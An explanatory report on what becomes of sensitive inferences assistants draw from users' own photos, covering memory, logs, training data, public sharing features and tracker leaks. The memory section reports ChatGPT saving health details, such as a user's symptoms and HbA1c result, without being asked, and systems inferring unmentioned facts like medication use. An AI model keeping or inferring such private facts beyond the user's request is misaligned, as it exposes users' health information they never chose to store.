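# What happens to sensitive inferences from users' own photos: memory, logs, training data and exposure

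## What remains after an assistant has read something private from a photo?

Many people show AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude photos of their own skin, bodies, medicines and test results and ask what these reveal. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT health-related questions, Scientific American reported. Users were already uploading test results and asking about symptoms before OpenAI announced a separate health tab that month, according to Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026). *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (2026) cites a survey from early 2026 in which 36% of adults who had used AI for health advice said a major reason was that they felt more comfortable looking up health questions privately. Yet mainstream chatbots currently fall outside the rules that protect health information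 in medical settings.

An inference is a conclusion that goes beyond what the evidence states. If a lab sheet shows an HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar) of 8%, "you probably have diabetes" is an inference. A *sensitive inference* uses evidence such as a photo to conclude something private that the person did not state, such as a fact about their health, body or sexuality. Research usually treats such inferences as an attack. For example, *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* (2025) defines attribute inference as deducing sensitive facts about someone from accessible data that may not disclose them directly. Here, the user is the person in the photo and asks for the inference. It is a *one-off inference* if the user wants one answer and says nothing about keeping it.

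### From pixels to a diagnosis

Vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text, make these inferences. *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models* (Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues, 2024) describes the common design. The model converts the image and the question into tokens, small units represented as lists of numbers, and one network processes them together and writes the reply piece by piece. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Image Inputs FAQ*, ChatGPT resizes each image first, and the model does not process the file name or the metadata, which can include the time and place of the photo. The model does not need to look the rash up in a catalogue, because training has linked visual patterns, such as redness, scaling or a sharp border, to the words people write about them. Tömekçe and colleagues distinguish this kind of inference from memorisation,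 in which a model reproduces material from its training.

*Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on photographs from hospital skin consultations. Dermatologists who reviewed some of the answers traced most failures to missed or misread visual features. The strongest model, GPT-4.1, which is now old, had the right diagnosis among its top three in 24.65% of cases from the image alone, and in 38.93% when it also received the referring clinician's notes. Users who want a good answer therefore have a reason to type in symptoms, medicines and medical history, which become part of the conversation along with the photo.

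Assistants give these answers readily. In *Effect of Fitzpatrick Skin Type Prompting on Diagnostic Accuracy*, Bhagwat, Wittles and colleagues (2026) submitted 656 photos of biopsied skin lesions to ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with four wordings for each photo. All 5,248 requests produced a ranked list of diagnoses, although OpenAI's FAQ warns against using image input for medical advice. With the plainest wording, ChatGPT's first diagnosis was correct for 23.0% of the photos and Gemini's for 31.6%. The test was hard because each request included only one photo and no history, and both models now have successors. In *Comparative Expert Evaluation of Multimodal Large Language Models for Pediatric Rash Diagnosis*, Lahut, Erdede and Sezer Yamanel (2026) gave the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok a short history and photos of 15 childhood rashes. Paediatricians gave the top two of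 five grades in 82.2% of their ratings for usefulness and safety, but at least one assistant missed the diagnosis in nine of the 15 cases.

An assistant's wrong conclusion about a photo persists as easily as a right one. In the test by Bhagwat and colleagues, Gemini listed some form of cancer among its three suggestions for more than three quarters of the benign lesions.

### The forearm example

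Suppose a user photographs a rash on their forearm, uploads the picture and asks what it is. A medicine box in the background has a readable label for sertraline, an antidepressant. The assistant replies that the rash looks most like contact dermatitis, a skin reaction to something the person has touched, and suggests seeing a doctor if it spreads. The user closes the app, thinking the matter is over.

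What remains depends on the service and its settings. ChatGPT is a useful example because OpenAI documents it in some detail. The conversation stays in the user's account as a transcript. ChatGPT also automatically saves eligible uploads to a file store called Library, where the user can filter for images, according to OpenAI's *Using Library to manage files in ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* explains that the transcript and the Library file are separate copies.

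*Assistant memory* is information about a user that an assistant carries from one conversation into later ones. It can be a *saved memory*, which is a separate short note that the assistant writes at the user's request or on its own initiative, or a broader profile that the assistant draws from past chats and files and keeps updating. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes both. In the forearm case, a saved memory might read "has contact dermatitis", omitting the original qualifier "looks most like". In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from ChatGPT users and found that 96% were created without an explicit instruction. They found health information in the memories of 35% of participants, apparently counting only the 65 people who had any entries.

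The provider holds other copies. A *log* is a provider's stored record of conversations and system activity, whether or not the user can see it. *Training data* is material a developer uses to adjust a model's internal parameters, and nobody can later remove it from the model the way one deletes a file. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on chats from personal accounts unless the user opts out. On its page about consumer data, OpenAI says that this includes images and files, and that it may send selected portions of content to outside contractors for annotation.

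The last kind of copy is a shared link, which the user creates. Anyone with a link from a personal account can open it, and the shared conversation can include images. OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* tells users to leave health information out of shared content.

| What may now exist | What it holds in the forearm case | Who can see it | Does the user know it exists? |
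|---|---|---|---|
| Image file | The photo, medicine box included | The user, anyone else with access to the account, and authorised staff and contractors for limited purposes | Perhaps not: saving is automatic, though the file appears in Library |
| Transcript | The photo, the question and the answer | The same people | Yes, from the chat history |
| Saved memory | "Has contact dermatitis" | The user, in the settings; the assistant can draw on it in later chats | Only if they check, or a later answer mentions it |
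| Profile from past chats | Skin trouble, perhaps an antidepressant | The user sees a summary; the assistant can draw on more | In part |
| Logs | Traces of the exchange, possibly including a memory the user has deleted | Authorised staff | As a general possibility, from the help pages |
| Sample for human review | An excerpt of the conversation | Staff or contractors who investigate, check or annotate it | As a general possibility |
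| Training example | The question and answer, perhaps the photo, after steps to reduce personal information | People who prepare the data; inside the model there is no file to open | As a general possibility, from the settings |
| Shared link | A snapshot of the conversation | Anyone with the link | Yes, but not necessarily of copies that recipients have saved |

Most of these rows don't apply to a temporary chat. ChatGPT keeps such chats out of the history, memory and training, though OpenAI may hold a copy for a limited time for safety purposes.

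The last column is the least certain, even for a user who checks. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) fed facts about invented people to five commercial assistants and then asked for those facts one by one. On average, the questions recovered 21 percentage points more of the facts than the memory pages displayed. *FORGETMENOT* distinguishes *visible* memory, which the user can open, from *internal* memory, which may stay hidden. Questions measure internal memory only indirectly, since outsiders cannot inspect it, but the gap suggests that an empty memory page is poor evidence that nothing remains.

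### Keeping, reusing and exposing

The user asked for an answer. They did not ask anyone to keep it, reuse it or expose it, and these are separate acts.

*Keeping* means that a copy remains after the assistant has answered. A transcript that sits unread for years has only been kept. Some users will be glad of this, because if the rash returns next month, an assistant with a record of the first one can compare the two and ask about the same soap.

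*Reusing* means putting the copy to another purpose, such as personalising a reply on a different subject, training a model or doing research. *From Images to Tasks* (Ye, Counts and colleagues, 2026) is a careful example. To learn what tasks users bring to Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, the researchers studied 42,617 conversations in which people had uploaded images. Automated systems first removed identifying details and reduced each conversation to two summaries of at most 50 words. The researchers worked from these summaries, apart from checking 200 conversations against the originals. This greatly limited exposure, but it was still reuse because the conversations served the researchers' purpose rather than the users'.

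*Exposing* means that the photo or the answer reaches someone the user did not intend to share it with. This can happen without any decision by the provider, such as when a flatmate borrows the laptop and opens Library, or when the user posts the conversation to a public feed without realizing it is public, as some users of Meta's AI app did in 2025. Human review is both reuse and exposure, because the contractor who annotates the answer about the rash also reads it.

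A single permission covers all this badly. The same user may welcome the record, tolerate the research and be appalled by the contractor.

### Why the answer can matter more than the photo

Most people would learn more from the words "contact dermatitis" than from a photo of a reddish forearm. A program can also find those words among millions of conversations without analysing a single image. The phrase is easier than a photo to include in text such as a memory note or a web search. OpenAI says ChatGPT may use remembered details to write search queries.

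*Rethinking Visual Privacy* (Tsaprazlis, Feng and colleagues, 2026) ranks what an image can reveal on four levels, by how much outside information someone would need to do harm with it. A recognisable face or a passport number is at the top because it identifies a person on its own. An inferred medical condition is on the second level because it identifies nobody by itself, but becomes harmful or discriminatory once someone can link it to an identifiable person. When an assistant stores the condition in a user's account, often beside a name and an email address, that link exists from the start.

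Some photos can do more harm than the text an assistant writes about them. A nude photo can harm someone just by being seen, whatever the assistant wrote about it, and a distinctive tattoo may identify the person to a stranger. A doctor could also use the detail in a photo to correct the assistant's mistaken answer, but couldn't do so from a stored note alone.

That detail supports conclusions nobody asked for. Tömekçe and colleagues mainly studied pictures without people in them. In one, a model recognised a football team's logo on a dormitory wall and inferred that the occupant probably lived in Wisconsin. When a clue was too small to read, models could choose which part of the image to enlarge. More capable models were more accurate, so a photo that reveals little to today's assistant may reveal more to a later one.

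The sertraline box is easier to identify than the logo. Ye and colleagues found that reading text was the third most common capability in the Copilot conversations, with 7,136 sessions. *SMMBench* (2026), a test of AI agents' memory, includes a task in which the agent must recognise hydrocortisone cream in a picture and pass its name to a drug-information tool. An assistant could conclude from the box in the kitchen that the user takes an antidepressant, and so probably has depression or an anxiety disorder. *MultiPriv* (2025), which covers more than 50 vision-language models, identifies this kind of reasoning, more than perception alone, as the main source of privacy risk.

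The conclusion could be false, since the box may belong to someone else in the household. It could also be useful, because sertraline can cause a rash and a doctor would ask about medicines. An assistant may therefore have a good reason to mention the box in its reply but no good reason to record "takes antidepressants" in a lasting profile.

### What the user's own photo settles

The central question is whether a user who agrees to one such inference also agrees to what happens to it afterwards. Because the photo is the user's own, the separate concern about analysing a stranger's body without permission does not apply. People may show their arm to whomever they like, and an assistant would not protect anyone by refusing to look on privacy grounds.

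A user who sends a photo of a rash chooses to share the photo, but doesn't yet know whether the reply will name a reaction to soap or a sexually transmitted infection, so they can't consider whether they want that reply on file. The photo may also reveal facts about other people, such as a partner if the box is theirs.

A provider can respond that the user chose the service, that its help pages disclose most of these copies, and that its settings let the user prevent several of them. Whether that is enough disclosure and choice for valid consent is a separate question from whether the user expected the copies. The response is convincing evidence that the user expected the transcript, which is visible in the chat history. It is much less convincing for a note that the assistant wrote without being asked, or for an excerpt that a contractor reads.

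## How do private conversations about health and bodies become public?

In the best-documented cases of private chatbot conversations becoming public, users published the conversations themselves by pressing a button, and many seem not to have understood what it did. This happened in 2025 through a public feed in Meta's AI app and through links to ChatGPT and Grok conversations that search engines listed, and again in July 2026 through links to Claude conversations.

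### From a chat to a public post

Meta launched a standalone app for its assistant, Meta AI, on 29 April 2025. In the launch announcement, Meta (2025) described the app's "Discover" feed as a place to see how other people were using AI, and promised that "nothing is shared to your feed unless you choose to post it". The app replaced Meta View, the companion app for Meta's camera glasses, so some people received it as an update to software they already had. By mid-June people had downloaded it 6.5 million times, according to data from the analytics firm Appfigures cited in MediaPost's *Meta AI Personal Chats Appearing In Public Search Feed*.

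Conversations in the Meta AI app started out private. To publish one, the user tapped "Share" and then "Post", a Meta spokesman said in Business Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg has created the saddest place on the internet* (2025). Meta said publishing took four steps, according to City AM's *Inside the privacy risks of Meta's new AI app*, while Android Authority's *Meta AI's public feed is a gold mine of accidental oversharing* (2025) counted two steps and a small disclaimer.

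Posts carried the user's identity because people logged in with an Instagram or Facebook account. 404 Media's *Meta Invents New Way to Humiliate Users With Feed of People's Chats* reports that almost all of the personal chats were easy to tie to real people. Futurism (2025) found that public questions showed the name on the linked account, which for most users is their real name. Profile pages also grouped posts by user, so a reader who found one health question could also find that person's other posts. Some posts were open to people without the app. Malwarebytes' *Your Meta AI chats might be public, and it's not a bug* describes a sensitive conversation that the writer could read without logging in.

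Suppose the user with the rash on their forearm wanted to show their partner the assistant's answer. According to Make Tech Easier's *Master These Tricks to Keep Your Meta AI Chats Private*, the app at one stage let users send a chat to friends only after posting it to Discover. The user would tap Share, as in any other app, and then Post. Strangers could then read the conversation under the user's name, and probably see the photo with the sertraline box in it.

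### What journalists saw in the feed

In late April the feed was mostly generated images, with a few personal questions. Business Insider's reporter returned some weeks later and found more personal posts, including medical questions, requests for weight-loss tips, messages about grief, and a draft letter to a judge with a phone number and an email address. Futurism found questions about digestion and sexual health, and detailed discussions of medical history. Justine Moore, a technology investor whose posts on X drew attention to the feed, reported seeing medical and tax records and home addresses in an hour of browsing, according to Gizmodo. Digital Watch's *Meta AI adds pop-up warning after users share sensitive info* mentions attempts at self-diagnosis.

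Users' own images also became public. The BBC, in a report that Graphic Online republished as *Meta AI searches made public*, found photos of school and university test questions that people had uploaded to get answers. City AM lists veterinary bills with home addresses, school disciplinary forms and medical details among the uploads, and Digital Watch mentions edits of private photos. None of these three accounts describes a photo of someone's skin or body uploaded for a diagnosis, but the feature that displayed the other images would presumably have displayed such a photo too.

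The audio was perhaps worse, because when someone posted a spoken exchange with the assistant, anyone could play the recording. Futurism found one that ran for more than an hour. An early warning from Fast Company described a spoken question about a supplement in which the speaker also revealed their age and that they had been through menopause. Business Insider's reporter heard at least two recordings from people who seemed not to know they had turned on the microphone. One of them was talking to a co-worker, who had presumably not agreed to be recorded.

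The same reporter wrote that most of the feed was harmless and much of it was boring: silly pictures, recipes, and questions about how to use the app.

### What the screens told users

In its defence, Meta said that chats stayed private unless the user chose to share them, and that sharing took several steps in order to slow people down. Users did have to tap through those steps before a chat was posted, so Futurism exaggerated when it warned that anything a user asked was liable to end up in the feed.

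Tapping "Share" and then "Post" is evidence that a user chose to publish only if the user knew what the buttons do. In most apps, "Share" leads to a choice of recipients, and the word "Post" alone doesn't specify who will see it. Android Authority thought many users believed that the Share button saved the chat privately, and Moore thought they took the feed for a private journal. Both were guessing from the posts. Rachel Tobac, a security expert quoted in Engadget's *Meta warns users to 'avoid sharing personal or sensitive information'*, said people had learned from other chatbots that nobody else sees their prompts, so they did not expect a social feed. When Gizmodo asked Meta why so many users might have posted by mistake, the company did not answer.

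Meta's best evidence is a pop-up message warning users that "Prompts you post are public and visible to everyone" and advising them not to share personal or sensitive information. The wording is clear, but the timing weakens Meta's defence. The BBC quoted the message on about 13 June 2025, and days later Engadget, crediting Business Insider with the discovery, reported it as a new addition. Meta had probably introduced it only shortly before. If so, it is weak evidence of what users saw in April and May, when some of the posts in these reports went up. Engadget also noted that the warning seemed to appear only the first time someone shared.

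The feed's prominence also matters, because users who had scrolled past strangers' conversations had some reason to guess where their own posts would go. Accounts differ on how prominent it was. Futurism described a new user's first screen in June as a sparse page of suggested prompts. In August, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) wrote in *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy preferences* that the iPhone app opened on the public feed.

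Willison also captured the sharing screen as it stood on 3 August. By then, users could choose "Post to feed", with an explanation that anyone could see the conversation, or "Share a link", for sending it to specific people. Willison thought the wording was excellent but suspected that Meta had only recently rewritten it, and still expected some users to press the wrong option because people hurry through dialogs without reading them.

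The critics therefore have the better case for the first weeks, when a user could complete both steps without being told plainly that everyone could see the chat. Their case is weaker for the period after the warning was added, but the interface still had a fault. If Make Tech Easier's account is right, someone who wanted to show a chat to one friend had to publish it to everyone. A warning does not fix that, but a separate button for sharing a link does.

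### Mozilla's petition and the end of the feed

The Mozilla Foundation, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, ran the most visible campaign. In the first version of its petition, *Meta: Shut Down Your Invasive AI Discover Feed*, the foundation called on Meta to close the feed until it had real privacy protections. It also wanted Meta to notify everyone whose conversations might have become public, let users opt out of AI training on all its platforms, and disclose how many people had unknowingly shared private information.

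More than 10,000 people signed, and Meta contacted the Mozilla Foundation. By 12 June the foundation had dropped its demands for a shutdown and for the number of people affected. It now asked for clear visual signs that a prompt was going public, plainer text at the moment of sharing, phones' standard sharing menu, and a notice to people who had posted, explaining how to delete what they had not meant to share. In an update on 3 July, the foundation said that Meta had briefly made a warning screen mandatory, and asked Meta to make this permanent.

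Engadget noted that by mid-June the feed already seemed to contain fewer text conversations and more generated pictures and videos. In September 2025 Meta put Vibes, a feed of short AI-generated videos, at the centre of the app. Meta's announcement, *Introducing Vibes* (2025), did not mention Discover. Gánem (2025) reported in *Meta Launches Short-Form AI-Generated Video Feed* that Vibes would replace Discover, whereas Android Central's *Meta AI app has a new 'Vibes' feed, full of AI-generated videos* said Vibes would join it.

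Meta appears to have replaced the old kind of post, such as a text conversation about a symptom, with AI-generated videos. According to a 2026 help page from Meta, people can now post only these videos and have to animate a still image before posting it. A video can still include a user's own photo, because Meta lets people make videos from images they upload. Posts remain public and appear in search results.

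The app's command to delete all chats and media leaves public posts in place, according to Meta's instructions from November 2026. Users must remove those posts with a separate command. A posted voice recording stays available until the user deletes the post.

### Links that search engines found

Other chatbots had no public feed but did have shared links. Each link opens a web page whose address is too long to guess, so the page is private in practice as long as only the recipients know the address. That protection disappears if a search engine indexes the page, meaning that it adds the page to those it can show in results. A company can tell search engines to leave such pages out.

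On 30 July 2025, Fast Company's *Google could be reading your ChatGPT conversations* reported that a Google search brought up nearly 4,500 shared ChatGPT conversations. Some users had written about addiction, abuse, their mental health or their sex lives. ChatGPT did not display their names, but some had given enough detail to identify themselves. Fast Company warned that the count was probably incomplete. Within a week, Cox (2025), in *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google*, reported that a researcher had downloaded nearly 100,000 of them, and OpenAI could not recall that copy by changing its own pages.

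These conversations could appear in web searches only if the user, after creating a link, ticked a box labelled "Make this chat discoverable". A line in smaller type explained what the box did. *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google* (Morris, 2025) reports that OpenAI at first called the labelling "sufficiently clear". The company removed the option days later. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, conceded that the feature created "too many opportunities for folks to accidentally share things they didn't intend to", and said the company was working to have the pages removed from search results. Ars Technica's *ChatGPT users shocked to learn their chats were in Google search results* reports that a Google spokesperson held OpenAI fully responsible for the indexing.

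Many commenters could not see how anyone had misread the box, but Willison explained how it could happen. To understand it, a user had to know that a link can be public yet hard to find, that "web searches" meant other people's searches and not a search of their own history, and that a website can decide which of its pages Google lists. Willison's better point is that hardly anyone sending a chat to a friend also wants it to appear in Google. A user could reasonably assume that the box meant something else. OpenAI had asked permission for something so few people wanted that a ticked box was weak evidence of agreement.

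By August 2025, search engines had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, according to Nolan (2025), in *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot*. The conversations included medical and psychological questions. When users pressed the share button, xAI published the link on Grok's website and left it open to search engines, without asking them or giving a disclaimer. Forbes had broken the story two days before Nolan's article, in Martin (2025), *Elon Musk's xAI Published Hundreds Of Thousands Of Grok Chatbot Conversations*, and two users it contacted had not known that their chats were public. xAI had less excuse because other companies had already faced the problem. Google had removed conversations with its own chatbot, then called Bard, from search results in 2023, and OpenAI had withdrawn its checkbox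 for making shared chats searchable only weeks before.

The problem returned in July 2026, when Reddit users found that a particular search phrase produced a long list of shared Claude conversations. Anthropic replied that it does not give search engines a directory of shared chats, and that nobody can discover the links unless users share them (Nolan, *A trove of users' seemingly private conversations with Anthropic's Claude AI chatbot*, 2026). That assurance is limited, because a recipient may paste a link into a public page where a search engine can find it. The search phrase soon stopped working for conversations, but on the following Monday Axios could still find some of the documents and small apps that users had made with Claude and shared (*Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search*, 2026). Many of the conversation pages also stayed open to anyone who already had the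 address.

For someone who has photographed their own body, it also matters whether the shared page includes the picture. The services differed in this and in what went wrong.

| Service | What the user did | Could others see uploaded images? | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI, 2025 | Tapped Share, then Post | Yes, in some posts | The interface, and the notice until Meta added its warning |
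| ChatGPT, 2025 | Created a link and ticked a box | Unclear for the indexed chats; OpenAI says that shared conversations can now include images | The notice, which assumed too much knowledge |
| Grok, 2025 | Created a link | Yes: Martin found that people could open users' image files from the shared pages | The default, and the absence of any notice |
| Claude, 2026 | Created a link | Probably not: under the current rules of Anthropic, public links leave out attached files | The default, which left pages open to search engines |

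Leaving attachments out of a shared link protects a photo of a rash. It does little to protect the inference drawn from the photo, because the link still displays the assistant's reply, which includes the words "contact dermatitis."

### Chat titles that reach advertising companies

A conversation can also leave the service without the user sharing it. In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) examined the websites of 42 chatbots in May 2026, of which 25 were general-purpose and the rest specialised in health, law or education. The researchers opened accounts, accepted any cookie requests, typed the same questions into comparable services and recorded all the data the browser sent. On the health sites, one question described symptoms of anxiety and an interest in medication.

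They found that 21 of the 42 sent conversation titles to third-party trackers, companies whose scripts websites embed to measure visits and target ads. Nine sent the user's question word for word. Of the 13 general-purpose chatbots that leaked titles or questions, 11 also gave trackers the user's email address, so the trackers could link the conversation's subject to a person.

On an ordinary website, a tracking script reads the page title, which might be the name of a pair of shoes. A chatbot gives each conversation its own page, with a title that summarises what the user asked, so the same script picks up something like "Red itchy rash on forearm". Bekos and colleagues consider this inadvertent, since the trackers use the same method everywhere.

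This exposure is much narrower than a public post because the data goes to companies, not to the user's neighbours. The study also measured only text, not photos. But the user can't prevent the exposure by avoiding a share button, and there is no public page to take down. The fault is in the site's default setup, because the operator put ordinary advertising and analytics tools on a site where people describe their symptoms. It isn't a security failure in the usual sense, since the operator let the scripts in. A breach, in which an outsider steals files or finds an unprotected database, could expose the photos themselves, and a better sharing screen would not prevent it.

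### How many posts were accidental

Nobody outside the companies knows how often people publish these conversations by accident. Business Insider's reporter contacted more than 20 people whose posts had appeared on Discover. One replied, and he had not meant to publish his question, which was about repairing a car. Two Grok users reached by Forbes also confirmed that they hadn't known their conversations were public. These three cases show that accidents happened, but they can't be used to estimate a rate. Moore's impression that the feed was "almost entirely" older people with no idea they were posting publicly came from browsing, and journalists naturally picked the most startling examples.

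A sensitive subject doesn't prove that someone shared a conversation by mistake, either. People have discussed their illnesses on public forums for decades, sometimes under their own names, because they want answers from others with the same condition. Some of the ChatGPT users who ticked the box may have wanted others to read their conversations. What people did after sharing is better evidence. Engadget described one user who had added "keep this private" to posts that were already public. Someone who writes that has not agreed to publication, whatever they tapped. Whether the law would treat such a post as deliberately making the information public is a separate question.

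Meta could have produced a much better estimate of how many people had shared private information unknowingly. It presumably knew how many withdrew a post soon after making it, and how many decided not to post after seeing the warning. Mozilla asked for this count in its first petition but left it out of its revised demands.

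## What do assistants write into memory, and where does it come back?

People have to press a button to publish a conversation, even if they misunderstand what it does, but an assistant can save something to memory without the user pressing anything. It can pick out something the user wrote or uploaded during an ordinary chat and bring it up months later, in a conversation about holidays or in an email it drafts to the user's employer.

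### How ChatGPT remembers

The oldest part of ChatGPT's memory is a list of saved memories, which the model adds to while answering by calling an internal tool named "bio". A saved memory stays saved even if the user deletes the chat. OpenAI now calls this list the legacy version. In the newer version, "improved memory", ChatGPT keeps a broader summary of the user's circumstances and rewrites it as new conversations come in. The user can read and correct the summary, but OpenAI warns that it may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or drawn from sources that ChatGPT does not display individually.

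ChatGPT can also use past conversations and, depending on the user's plan and region, files in Library and connected apps such as Gmail. There is no separate limit on how much it can draw from past chats. If the forearm photo is still in Library, a later answer could in principle use both the photo and any note about it.

A language model doesn't recall earlier conversations by itself, so the service has to put the remembered text into the model's input each time. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest way to do this. The service puts the whole list of memories in the system prompt (the provider's instructions, which come before the user's message) and then adds the new question. The evidence that commercial assistants work like this comes mostly from people who got the assistants to reveal their system prompts, so it may be out of date.

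With this design, if the list includes "has contact dermatitis", the model receives that note even when the question is about birthday cakes, and has to ignore it. ChatGPT is more selective with past chats, which OpenAI says it consults only when they are likely to improve the answer.

ChatGPT shows a "Sources" list under some answers, naming the past chat, memory or file it used. The list may be incomplete, so a memory missing from it could still have shaped the answer. A temporary chat never adds to memory, but it can still read existing memories unless the user chooses "Unpersonalized" before starting.

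OpenAI is more cautious with its professional customers than with consumers. In ChatGPT for Healthcare, improved memory is off by default, and OpenAI tells organisations not to enter patients' health information when using it, because its agreement with them on handling such information does not cover the feature. OpenAI advises consumers to review their settings and use a non-personalised temporary chat if they do not want memory involved.

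### The rules on health

When OpenAI announced memory in February 2024, it said it had steered ChatGPT "away from proactively remembering sensitive information, like your health details", unless the user explicitly asked, according to Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you*. The company's help page still had a similar assurance when Dash and colleagues took a screenshot on 23 January 2026. They also cite a leaked copy of GPT-5's instructions, which told the model not to save sensitive data, overly personal details or short-lived facts unless the user asked.

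OpenAI has since removed that assurance and now tells users that "Sensitive information can appear in Memory if you share it with ChatGPT." The new wording may reflect a change in the product or only a more accurate description of it. It is also unclear how the wording applies to inferences from photos. A user who uploads a picture of a rash has shared the picture, but it is less clear that they have shared the diagnosis, which ChatGPT supplied.

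Google's rule restricts what its assistant, Gemini, brings up. Gemini began using past chats by default in August 2025, 9to5Google (2025) reported. In January 2026 Google added Personal Intelligence, which lets Gemini draw on other Google services, including the user's photo library. Users have to connect these services themselves, according to Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*. 9to5Google (2026) reported Google's promise that Gemini would avoid "proactive assumptions about sensitive data like your health" but would discuss such data if asked. The promise does not prevent Gemini from keeping a chat about a rash. It also offers little protection to users who ask about a rash, because they have already raised the subject of health.

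Anthropic has the strictest written rule of the three companies. It says that Claude does not store sensitive subjects such as health, religion or politics in memory by default. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude's memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026) reported that on 25 August 2026 the company announced a setting that lets users include them. With the setting on, Claude notifies the user each time it saves something sensitive and does not search old conversations for more, according to Engadget's *Claude's memory now works across both chats and Cowork sessions*. Anthropic explained that some people may find it useful for Claude to remember things that others consider sensitive.

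Even with memory for sensitive topics switched on, Claude won't save government identity numbers, criminal history or immigration status, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Anthropic's help page states that unpausing memory turns on both ordinary memory and memory for sensitive topics, so users may want to check the sensitive-topics setting afterwards.

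Meta announced a personal agent called Muse in September 2026. According to *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), it too personalises its help using what it has learned from earlier interactions and connected apps.

### What ChatGPT has saved about real users

The best evidence of what ChatGPT saves comes from users who gave researchers their own records. EU law entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them. Dash and colleagues studied the ChatGPT histories that 80 regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States, had obtained this way. The histories contained 2,050 saved memories.

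To find out who had initiated each memory, the researchers searched the user's preceding message for wording such as "remember", "note that" or "save". Only 84 messages contained any, so they concluded that ChatGPT had written 96% of the memories unilaterally. A word search can miss requests phrased another way, so the 96% is strictly the share without a detected request. However, the search would have had to miss hundreds of requests for the conclusion to change much.

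They then gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the definitions in EU law and asked it to label every entry. It classified 151 entries (7%) as *special-category data*, such as information about health, religion or sex life, which EU law protects more strictly. Health was the most common kind, appearing in 61% of these entries, or about 92. In one case, a woman described her symptoms and a high HbA1c result and asked whether she could have diabetes. ChatGPT saved her age, weight category, symptoms and test result, although she hadn't asked it to.

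The per-person percentages are based only on the 65 donors who had any memories. Of those, 35 (54%) had at least one special-category entry, and about 23 (35%) had health information on file. As shares of all 80 donors, the figures would be 44% and 29%.

The labels are also imprecise. Two of the researchers labelled 100 English-language memories by hand and agreed with each other 88% of the time, but with GPT-4o only 74% on average. That average covers both ordinary personal data and special-category data, so it doesn't show how far off the 7% might be. The 96% doesn't depend on these labels.

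A larger but rougher audit found a similar pattern. In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella analysed 12,112 memories from 766 users, using GPT-5 to label them. Only 0.6% showed any sign that the user had asked for the memory to be saved. About 65% contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working style.

Garimella found 23 memories containing medical records and checked some by hand, all of which were highly specific. One listed six psychiatric and other medicines, most with doses. Others recorded fertility treatment and mental health diagnoses. Garimella describes the audit as a first pass, made in a few hours with AI coding tools, and warns that some results may be wrong.

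Twenty-three entries are less than 0.2% of the total, compared with 7% in the study by Dash and colleagues. The two results are compatible because medical records are a much narrower category than special-category data, which includes any mention of an illness. In both studies, sensitive entries are a small part of what ChatGPT saves. The per-person figures are more worrying because one entry is enough to record someone's condition.

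Neither study isolates memories that began with a photo. A list of medicines and doses could have come from a typed message or a picture of the boxes, and the saved text would look the same. Dash and colleagues mention uploads only to explain why their automated check found no support for some memories. The user may have supplied the information in a file, and the check did not include files.

In that check, GPT-4o compared each memory with what the user had written and with earlier memories. It rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. If ChatGPT diagnosed dermatitis from a photo and saved the diagnosis, the user's messages would probably not contain it, so the memory would get a low rating. Such memories were therefore probably a small minority of these users' memories. But the donors were not selected for uploading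 photos of their bodies, and the proportion could be much higher among people who do.

### From a photo to a stored fact

Most memory systems store text, so a picture has to be put into words first. Usually, a model writes a general caption, such as "a forearm with a red patch, in a kitchen", and the memory system treats it as if the user had typed it.

Captions leave out much of what a photo shows. The model writes a caption before it is clear which details will matter, so it may omit a medicine box. A caption of a single photo also can't establish whose kitchen is pictured. These omissions give users some accidental privacy, because the system can't later retrieve what the caption left out.

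Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Personal Visual Memory from Explicit and Implicit Evidence*, designed a system called VisualMem to avoid this loss. It works in three stages:

1. **Interpretation in context.** VisualMem reads the picture together with the conversation around it. "This is my kitchen" indicates that the room belongs to the user, whereas "I'm visiting Marcus" indicates that it belongs to someone else.
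2. **Deferred commitment.** If it is still unclear whose room or belongings the picture shows, VisualMem keeps the picture and its conversation as "pending". It checks them again as more pictures arrive.
3. **Structured extraction.** Once the evidence is sufficient, VisualMem records relationships, recurring people and objects, and lasting facts about the user. It writes the facts out in words and passes them to an ordinary text memory.

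This process can store facts that the user never mentioned. In the researchers' example, a kitchen photo shows a cat bowl and a scratching post while the conversation is about something else, and the system concludes that the user has a cat. The same could happen with the sertraline box. In the forearm photo, the box might belong to anyone in the household, so the system could leave the picture pending. If the same box appeared months later on the bedside table in a photo of the user's new lamp, the system might record that the user takes sertraline, even though the user had asked only about a rash and a lamp.

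To test VisualMem, the researchers invented ten people and generated conversations and 1,718 pictures of their lives. Most of the conversations were distractions, and some pictures were deliberately misleading, such as one of a friend's living room. They asked 696 multiple-choice questions that depended on the pictures. VisualMem answered 84.1% correctly, compared with 56.0% for the best existing memory system. On facts that were visible only in a picture, it scored 77.9%, compared with 52.1%.

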